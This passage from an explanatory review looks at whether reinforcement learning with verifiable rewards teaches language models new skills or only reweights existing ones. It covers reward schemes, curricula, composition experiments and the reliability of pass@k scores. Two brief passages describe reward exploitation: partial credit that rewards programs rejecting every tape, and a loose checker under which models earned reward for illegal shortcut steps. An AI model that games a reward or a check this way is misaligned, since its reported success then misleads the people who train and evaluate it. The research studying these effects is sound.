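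Solutions to the original game existed only as images, so Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the programs and wrote new puzzles. The prompt explains the language in full. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as one blue mark followed by three red ones. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of them in 128 attempts.

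Sun and colleagues trained it using GRPO, with 48 puzzles per step, 16 rollouts per puzzle and no KL penalty. They tried three reward schemes:

1. **All or nothing.** The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test. It made no progress.
2. **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of tests that the program passed. This score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.
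3. **Partial credit, then all or nothing.** Training continued from the partial-credit model with the stricter reward. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole family.

The failure of the first scheme suggests that the starting model's real success rate was far below 2.3%, the highest rate consistent with 128 failures. At 2.3%, nearly a third of the groups of 16 would have contained a success. HAS is therefore a clear case of discovery at 128 samples, and probably at considerably more.

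Partial credit may have stalled because it also rewards programs that never check for the sequence. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which rejection is correct. The all-or-nothing reward gives such programs no credit, but the model can learn from it only once some of its programs pass every test, and the warm-up produced just enough of these.

The delayed rise also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with the original model on another puzzle family, REGEX. On REGEX, performance later collapsed. A warm-up does not always work. In the harder PREPEND family, the program has to put colours at the front of the tape, but its instructions can add them only at the end. The partial-credit score rose modestly, but no program passed all the tests.

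### What changed during the flat stretch

Sun and colleagues describe the sudden rise as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, and they call it grokking. The term refers to a network first memorising its training examples and only much later generalising to new ones. The match is loose because here the model was late to solve even the training puzzles.

But a model can be learning while its curve looks flat. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 correct programs over 450 steps. The push towards correct answers also grows with the success rate, so improvement speeds up. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.001% and doubles every 50 steps. It is only 0.5% after 450 steps, but reaches 8% at step 650 and 66% at step 800. On an ordinary plot, this looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough, even though the success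 rate doubled every 50 steps throughout.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern from the spread of difficulty in the training problems. When each level is only moderately harder than the last, progress on one level helps the model start solving the next, and accuracy rises smoothly. When the gap is large, the model has to become extremely reliable on the easier level before it does better than chance on the harder one, so the theory predicts a long plateau and then a sudden rise in accuracy.

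Sample answers published by Sun and colleagues give some idea of what the model learned. Asked for a program to detect a blue mark followed by three reds on a tape, the starting model proposed a sensible plan, using a chain of states to track how much of the sequence had appeared, but left out the required instruction names. Its program also rejected a tape at the first wrong colour, so it could accept only tapes that began with the sequence. The model wrongly listed a tape with an extra blue mark in front as one the program would accept. After RL, the model used the same plan but wrote valid instructions, and its program returned to the right earlier state after a mismatch.

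In this example at least, RL taught the model to track states correctly in an unfamiliar language, but the model already had the idea of tracking states. The result is a new solution by the sampling standard, but it looks more like a familiar method that had become reliable than a new method.

### Which skills carried over

Training on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles taught the right skill. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model learned HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, in which programs check whether a tape matches a pattern. Its success rate on HAS stayed low after training on COMPR, in which programs read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and HAS both depend on recognising sequences, so the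 result fits the earlier two-step example.

To test transfer more broadly, Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing Python programs that predict where bouncing objects will be at a given time. The training set had 1,000 simple problems in each of six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and several objects at once. The starting model could solve some of them, so an all-or-nothing reward worked without a warm-up. After about 200 steps, success on the training problems jumped to roughly 70%.

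| Test problems | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| Special setups that make the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

The most interesting success is that the model learned to combine skills. For example, after practising rotating containers and moving containers separately, it could handle containers that did both, which it had almost never managed before RL. Sun and colleagues caution that programs may be unusually easy to combine, because one can often join two pieces of simulation code without any new idea. Training brought almost no benefit on problems that required a different kind of solution.

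### A few solutions from a teacher

Sun and colleagues gave the model no solutions to imitate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* did, in small numbers. The study used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a set of about 1,950 mathematics problems, and repeated the following cycle three times:

1. Sample each problem 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
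2. Pick 20 to 43 problems that the model solves only after dozens of attempts or not at all, and fine-tune it on solutions written by a teacher model.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, keeping enough that the model can sometimes solve.

On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the starting models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, the models must also have lost 38 that they could solve before. That is about six gains for each loss, a far better ratio than in any of the models that Wu and colleagues examined.

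Some of the study's measurements are doubtful. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled for long reasoning, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 before training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no such training, scored 49.8%. The checker may have missed correct answers, or a length limit may have cut them off. If so, some of the gain came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH500 after training is also 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another, and the pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the study counts 86. The new schedule was not always better than ordinary RLVR, which reached a higher pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks.

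The teacher's role is the larger difficulty for the discovery view. The study compares its full method with ordinary RLVR but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so it can't separate what RL added from what the teacher supplied. Its training-set results have the same limitation. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 77 of the 113 training problems that were unsolvable at first became solvable, but over the three rounds the teacher had written solutions to 60 problems that the model could not solve at the time. The gains on test problems are more convincing, because a few dozen examples cannot contain the answers to them. But those examples may have taught the model to work more carefully, since the teacher's prompt asked for a check halfway through and a second approach to each problem.

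### Who supplied the missing information?

None of these successes came from running RL on the hard problems with a plain pass-or-fail reward. When Sun and colleagues tried that, the model learned nothing. It improved only after they gave it partial credit or chose suitable easier puzzles, and the curriculum study went further by providing worked solutions. A defender of the redistribution view can therefore argue that the researchers supplied the information the model lacked and RL only made use of it.

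The objection holds for the teacher's solutions, which were not sampled from the model being trained, so the method as a whole was not on-policy. The objection is weaker against partial credit. The model itself wrote every program in the HAS experiment, and the reward only scored each program, without showing what a better one would look like. The all-or-nothing reward also ran all of the same tests but discarded the number passed. With 20 tests, that number can take 21 values and so carries up to 4.4 bits of information about each program, while a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and none when every program fails.

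Selected easier problems are an intermediate case. They contain no solution to the hard problem, and the model still has to solve them itself. But someone had to know, or find out by trial, that REGEX would lead to HAS and COMPR would not. For an open problem, nobody may know which skills the solution needs. Partial credit is similarly limited because it is easy to get from a set of program tests but not from a mathematics problem with a single final answer. Sun and colleagues hope that proof checkers, simulations and detailed marking schemes can provide it in mathematics and science.

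The objection narrows the discovery claim but does not refute it. On-policy RL can make a model reliable at a task it previously failed in 128 attempts, if the rewards or the other training problems let it improve before its first complete success. The HAS result does not show that RL can find an isolated rare solution from pass-or-fail rewards alone, and the failed first run is evidence that it often can't.

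The same question applies to ProRL, whose gains its supporters attribute to long training. The model also received partial credit on programming, puzzle and instruction-following tasks, which made up just over half of the training problems. The puzzles came from 96 tasks of varied difficulty, which may have let the model progress from easier problems to harder ones. Before attributing the gains to training length, researchers would have to train for equally long on the same problems with pass-or-fail rewards.

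## Evidence for discovery in controlled experiments

The DELTA puzzles show that RL can make a model reliable on problems it had failed 128 times, but outsiders can't search the model's pretraining data to check whether the data already contained the method. Benchmarks have the same limitation, and a correct final answer doesn't show which method the model used.

Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the task. They write the rules, generate the training data and check every step of an answer with a program. Some also pretrain a model from scratch, so they know everything it has seen. They can then change the pretraining data and repeat the RL run to find out what RL depends on.

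### A solution too long to write down

Abdulsalam and colleagues built their task from an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to more than one letter. A contraction reverses an expansion by replacing a string with its letter. Suppose that c expands to ae and a expands to bc. The word bae then contracts to a in two steps:

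1. Replace ae with c, which turns bae into bc.
2. Replace bc with a.

They pretrained a small model on chains of random moves, each a single expansion or contraction. In the RL task, the model receives a word that a program made by repeatedly expanding one letter, and must contract it back to that letter. It has to write out the word before and after every step, and its answer can't exceed 256 tokens.

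This limit sets the difficulty. At level 1, the shortest step-by-step solution fits. At level 2 it is one step too long, and at level 5 four steps too long. A model can stay within the limit by merging steps, for example going straight from bae to a, which the paper calls a macro contraction. It can also carry out two unrelated contractions at once, such as turning dffae into bc when dff contracts to b and ae to c. Neither kind of merged step appeared in pretraining.

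| Level | Steps over the limit | Starting model, 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each level had only 16 test problems, so 6.25% is a single problem. But the starting model failed all 32,768 attempts at levels 4 and 5, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.01%. After RL training that stopped at level 3, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. This counts as discovery at a budget of 1,024 samples per problem.

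The token limit causes part of the starting model's failure, since with more tokens the model might have reached some of the same letters one step at a time. But the limit can't be the whole cause, because the step-by-step solution fits within it at level 1, and the starting model still solved only 10 of the 16 problems there in 1,024 attempts.

### From single steps to merged ones

The shortcuts appeared late in training. For roughly the first 5,000 iterations of RL, the model's successful answers consisted mostly of ordinary contractions, but then macro contractions became more common. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, and by about iteration 12,500 it used macros more often than ordinary contractions. Parallel contractions emerged later still. By the end of training, most macros in its answers were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing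 learned shortcuts rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

The reward was pass-or-fail throughout. When Sun and colleagues applied the same kind of reward directly to their hardest puzzles, their model learned nothing. The mix of training problems probably explains the difference. Level 1 made up 60% of the problems here, and the model could already solve some of those. A merged step learned at level 1 would also have shortened its answers at levels 2 and 3.

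### Learning from failed attempts

The reward program checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could earn the reward even if it took an illegal step, such as replacing a string with a letter that never expands to it. To see how the training method affects such steps, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the model with rejection fine-tuning, using the same prompts and the same number of rollouts per prompt.

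Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems. Both methods tried many shortcuts. Most of the shortcuts from rejection fine-tuning were illegal, while GRPO found more legal ones and its illegal ones stayed rare.

GRPO's use of failures can explain this. In a group of G rollouts with n correct, let k⁺ be the number of correct rollouts that contain a certain kind of step, and k⁻ the number of wrong ones that do. Adding up the advantages of these rollouts gives the step a total push whose sign is that of

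k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

the share of correct rollouts with the step minus the share of wrong rollouts with it. Suppose that two rollouts in a group of eight are correct. An illegal shortcut appears in one of the two correct rollouts and in five of the six wrong ones. The difference is 50% minus 83%, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the six failures and imitates both correct answers in full, including the illegal step. A legal macro that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one scores 100% minus 17%, so GRPO reinforces it.

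The formula leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and predicts only the direction of the update. The difference between the methods also depends on learning repeatedly from small batches. With unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning on fresh samples would move the model in the same direction as the policy gradient. That may be why rejection fine-tuning did so well early on.

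### The pretraining that merged steps need

Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining data by making contractions more or less likely whenever one was possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction is chosen one time in four when all moves have equal weight, and four times in seven when contractions have a weight of 4 and expansions a weight of 1. A higher weight produces more contractions and longer unbroken runs of them.

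When pretraining gave contractions little extra weight, RL never reliably produced merged steps. With more weight, merged steps appeared earlier and in greater numbers. A control model was pretrained on about as many contractions as a model with a weight of 2, but fewer in a row, and it did little better than a model with no extra weight. So knowing each rule separately was not enough for RL to compress a sequence. The model also needed pretraining in which contractions followed one another.

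### The same test on a pretrained model

A test that uses letters with arbitrary meanings does not show whether the model learned an operation or memorised particular strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false values through gates. The exclusive or of two values, written ⊕, is true when exactly one of them is true, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. The step-by-step method removes one gate per line, while a macro removes several at once.

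Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. Made-up tokens stood for the gates so that the model couldn't simply recall Boolean algebra from pretraining. GRPO then rewarded only correct final answers, with a limit of 128 tokens. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels, respectively, within 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions used a macro, and an exact check found no invalid steps in them.

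| Merged step | Needed during RL | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The program renamed the variables in every circuit, so the model could not have memorised strings. The model also used a macro that training had never required, but this macro resembles the two it had practised, since all three remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never used the last simplification in the table, which works differently.

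The starting model may have failed the longer circuits partly because fine-tuning had trained it to remove only one gate per line. A prompt asking it to merge steps might have led it to solve some of them without RL, much as a suggested opening made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code.

### Composing functions

The best-known controlled study of composition used a larger model but had less control over what the model had seen before. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string-transforming functions, each with a meaningless name, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, if f removes repeated adjacent letters and g appends a string's reverse, then g(f(hello)) is "helooleh".

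Yuan and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model answered single-function problems with the function's code in view, and they fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the code removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second, the model never saw the code, and RL rewarded correct outputs on single-function problems, problems with two nested functions, or both. The test problems combined functions left out of the second stage.

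| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

After RL on single functions, the model applied them correctly about 90% of the time. If it had applied each function as reliably in two-function problems, it would have solved 81% of them, but it solved fewer than 25%. It mainly lacked the ability to combine functions. Training on two-function problems also improved accuracy on longer chains, from 1% to 15% with four functions.

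Yue and colleagues found that the starting model overtakes the trained model as the number of attempts increases. Problems with five functions showed the opposite pattern. On these, a model trained on one- and two-function problems led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On the easy problems, its lead shrank with more attempts, as it does on standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill.

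The model's mistakes also changed. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the composition more than half the time, usually by analysing only one of the functions. After RL on two-function problems, it never ignored the composition, and in 55% of its answers it handled the nesting correctly but made a mistake inside one function.

Rejection fine-tuning may have done so badly here for the same reason Abdulsalam and colleagues found in their grammar. The word "planet" has no repeated letters, so an answer that skips the function for removing them can still be right. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to imitate that answer, but RL would discourage skipping functions because it is much more common in wrong answers.

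It is less certain that composition was new to the model. Llama's pretraining data very probably included nested function calls, and the first stage then trained it on about 116,000 answers that each used a single function. RL may have partly restored an ability that this stage had suppressed. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that, in a large pretrained model, learning to compose is hard to distinguish from amplifying an ability to compose that the model learned in pretraining.

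### When the component skills are missing

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether composition carries over to Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They did no RL on Countdown itself. A model with basic training in Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on composed string functions raised this to 35%, while RL on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model with the same string training but no basic training in Countdown failed completely.

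*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined this condition more directly, using invented biographies. In a typical question, the model has to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model must recall the partner and their occupation from training. Answering therefore takes two skills, finding a fact in the prompt and recalling facts from memory.

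Researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on one of two skills or on both, then trained each copy with RL on the same 12,800 questions combining the two skills. RL nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills, including on questions about relations that had not appeared in any question it had trained on. Models with only one skill did not generalise well. The RL-trained model with both skills also stayed clearly ahead of its starting model when each had 512 attempts. When the starting model had instead learned the combined questions directly, it caught up with its RL-trained version within 32 attempts.

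Cheng, Yin and colleagues conclude that RL creates new skills if the model has the component skills and otherwise only amplifies existing ones. The claim that RL creates new skills is too strong, because the model with both component skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions before RL, so it could often combine them. Either supervised training or RL on as few as 50 combined examples improved it significantly. The experiment does show that having the component skills matters more than starting accuracy. Models fine-tuned on small amounts of combined data started at about the same accuracy as the model with both skills but gained almost nothing from RL.

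### When the components are not enough

In other experiments, RL did not teach the model to combine skills it already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained several algebra problems so that each answer fed into the next. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, but brought no improvement if fine-tuning had included only single problems. The paper describes the latter result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

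The difficulty of the RL problems may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible composition, which their model sometimes got right before RL. *Select and Improve* trained on chains of three to five parts. If a model links one part to the next correctly 10% of the time, it gets all three links of a four-part chain right about once in 1,000 attempts, even if it makes no other mistake. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would then contain a success.

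*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result from programs that transform grids using 119 basic operations. After fine-tuning on single operations only, GRPO produced no two-step solutions. Fine-tuning on two-step examples helped only if no single operation could do the same job as the two steps. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so that example doesn't force the model to combine operations. Models solved 17% to 25% of the two-step tasks within 64 attempts when the examples required two operations, compared with at most 2.2% when one was enough.

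GRPO then added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. Success on three- and four-step tasks did not rise. Ma and Anand conclude that the fine-tuning data fix how deeply a model can compose and that RL cannot go further. Their results limit this conclusion, because the fine-tuned model solved only about 1% of the three- and four-step tasks, so RL had few successes to learn from. Still, Yuan and colleagues saw improvement on chains longer than any in training and Ma and Anand saw none, so RL does not automatically extend chains.

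### Changing each stage of training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to find when each result appears. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, the easiest needing 7 to 10 operations and the hardest 17 to 20. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

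On problems as long as those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the length of the problems it trained on. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 both within that range and at 15 to 20 operations, where the starting model had scored near zero. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but occasionally succeeds. Training on much harder problems was less effective.

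This pattern fits the earlier calculation that most learning comes from problems a model sometimes solves. It may also reconcile the two camps, since it supports the discovery camp's claim that RL adds more on tasks that earlier training covered poorly, such as DELTA's puzzles and Yuan's functions.

Another experiment used problems in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school, and varied how often the second setting appeared in pretraining. During pretraining, the model learned long problems in the first setting but saw only two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data or 0.1% of it, RL could not teach the model to solve longer problems there, even though half of the RL problems used that setting. With 1%, which is about 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion, RL succeeded on problems of up to 20 operations.

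They also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model continues to predict text, using data closer to the RL problems. With total computation fixed, using most of it for mid-training and a little for RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems requiring 11 to 14 operations. On problems requiring 15 to 20 operations, using more of it for RL worked better. Imitation took less computation to teach the model problems with available solutions, while RL did more to extend what it had learned to longer problems.

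### Which combinations come first

New combinations of the same steps can differ in structure as well as length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separate the two in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* and criticise earlier work for treating composition as mere chaining. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, and classified every answer by the structure of its arithmetic expression.

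The table shows how often an answer of each shape was correct after RL, for four-number answers in which division is the last operation.

| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Complex part first | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 83% |
| Complex part last | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 80% |

The models learned balanced shapes first and had most trouble when the complex part came last. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, but a model that writes from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has worked out that the bracket equals one third. The difficulty varies with model size and operation. When subtraction was the last operation, the largest model did slightly better with the complex part last than with it first. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of learning,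 which suggests that the order does not depend on the puzzles alone.

To test whether RL teaches new structures, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle based on A ÷ B + C or its four-number extensions. The trained model still learned to use these structures, the three-number version first. The starting model could already write such expressions, but it hardly ever did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RL therefore taught the model when to use structures it could already produce.

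Trained models also solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, though the training puzzles had at most four numbers.

### Whether a new combination is a discovery

If a new solution is one that the starting model fails to sample within a stated budget, several of these experiments produced new solutions. The grammar model is the clearest case because its merged steps were absent from pretraining and, before reinforcement learning, it failed the two hardest levels at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue for the same conclusion by analogy with people, who acquire many cognitive skills by combining simpler ones. A definition that excluded combinations would also exclude nearly everything people call a discovery, including new proofs built from known inference rules and AlphaGo's 37th move, which was an ordinary legal move.

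A defender of the redistribution view can reply that RL added none of the parts of these solutions. RL failed when pretraining left out a setting, when fine-tuning left out a component, and sometimes when earlier training had supplied every component but no example of combining them. In the grammar, it succeeded only when pretraining contained runs of contractions. On this account, pretraining determines which solutions RL can reach, and RL makes some of them likely enough for the model to use.

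The two answers give the same account of the experiments but define "new" differently. The conditions matter more than the definition for predicting what a training run will do. A run that can combine existing parts into unfamiliar solutions has very different prospects from one that can only refine existing solutions, even if neither can invent a missing part. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the chain. Yuan's 25 functions allow 625 ordered pairs and nearly 10 million chains of five.

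### From artificial tasks to natural ones

An artificial task can prove that RL can build a new procedure, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where pretraining has already covered many useful combinations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in real problems have less clear boundaries. Their notation, g(f(x)), also specifies which functions to apply and in what order, whereas choosing the steps is often the hardest part of a mathematics problem.

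Results on ordinary mathematics are mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) used generated mathematics problems to test models after RL on pairs of separate skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

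Both fit the finding of Yuan and colleagues that RL on single functions teaches little about composing them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Training on pairs can therefore improve performance on longer chains outside toy tasks. But these results are not evidence of discovery, because models that already solve 40% or more of the chains are becoming more reliable at a task they can do.

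The evidence from formal proofs is more tentative. Park and colleagues studied Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes machine-checkable proofs, focusing on steps that split a proof into two parts. In the fine-tuning data, the harder part came last in 35% of these proofs. In proofs that the model wrote for the same problems after RL, it came last in 29%. This matches the Countdown results, but the model from just before RL was not available, so they used the fine-tuning data as a substitute.

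## What repeated-sampling scores can show

In the controlled experiments, a program could check every step of an answer. On ordinary mathematics problems, the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so pass@k also counts correct answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning or luck. Yue and colleagues take the base model's high scores at large k as evidence of what it can solve by reasoning. Critics reply that much of the score comes from guessing.

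### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. One set of generated probability problems has only 30 different answers, and the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solves every problem within 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among those 30 answers would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

AIME answers are harder to guess, but they are still whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the budget that Yue and colleagues used, random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems, or 19 out of 30. Their RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model also solved 19 problems on AIME 2024, and its base model solved 23. Real models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in 1,024 attempts is still weak evidence that a model can solve a problem when the answer has at most three digits.

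*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought, the reasoning written before it, are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that pass both checks. Suppose that 10 of 1,024 attempts reach the correct answer but only two of those have correct reasoning. Pass@128 is then 74%, and CoT-Pass@128 is 23%.

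There were too many answers to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. The model checked each chain of thought three times for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and gave a verdict of yes or no each time. Wen and colleagues report the score under three rules, which require at least one yes, a majority or all three.

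One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, its RL-trained version. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model or overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model had a slight advantage on MATH500 and AMC23 and none on Minerva. Minerva contains many physics problems, while DAPO-32B had trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

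In one example, a base model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The problem involves colouring the corners of an octagon red or blue so that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. The correct counts for two, three and four blue corners are 28, 56 and 22, but the model gave 20, 40 and 46. Both sets add up to 106, so its final answer was right. This could be luck, since keeping only the correct answers from many samples favours those whose errors happen to cancel. The model may also have seen the answer during pretraining.

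Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only final answers favours sound reasoning on average, if sound chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. Suppose 10% of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for flawed ones. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is then about +1.4 for a sound chain and −0.16 for a flawed one.

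The theorem explains how RL can improve reasoning that the verifier never checks. The mechanism is still redistribution, because the model must already produce some sound chains of reasoning. The effect also weakens as training succeeds, because a group of samples with only right answers doesn't change the model, even if half the chains are flawed. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but many of those answers still contained reasoning errors.

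### How far to trust the judge

Judging three times helps only if the judge's errors are independent. If they are, a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of flawed chains would accept only 0.1% of them three times in a row. But the same model is likely to miss the same error each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is fallible and that they tested few trained models, all on mathematics.

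The judge may also be harder on the base model, which writes shorter answers, because the judge's instructions count missing steps as errors. When Wu and colleagues measured the same two models on AIME 2024, answers averaged 1,247 tokens for the base model and 6,908 for DAPO-32B. Some of the base model's rejected chains may have been correct but terse. Wen and colleagues confirmed some verdicts by hand, but they concentrated on base-model answers with flawed reasoning. Such checks show whether the reported flaws are real, but they are weaker evidence of how often the judge rejects sound work.

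Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses, so they read some of the answers themselves. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck should matter most. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when told to answer without reasoning. The pass@k curves showed the same trend on the remaining 18 problems. On the hardest of these, the base model produced a sound chain for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model did so for four of six.

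These counts are tiny, but they suggest that guessing inflated both models' scores to a similar degree. They don't directly contradict Wen and colleagues, because the models were smaller and were trained with different RL. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise found valid reasoning behind most of a random sample of correct answers, especially at larger k.

People can also disagree about what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues present a base model's answer to a problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents as an example of correct reasoning. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. A reader who cares about the method would accept this answer, but a judge following Wen and colleagues' instructions should reject it.

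The programming results are better evidence, because guessing is unlikely to succeed there and the curves still crossed. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper as a counterexample because it reported a lasting lead for its RL-trained model on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. But when Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version and its starting model 2,048 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 64.1% and the trained model 63.4%, a difference of one problem. Guessing is therefore a good reason to distrust large-k scores on AIME, but it can't explain every case in which the curves cross.

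### What a run of failures shows

After n independent failures, the exact 95% upper bound on a model's success rate, which 3/n approximates, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible (95%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

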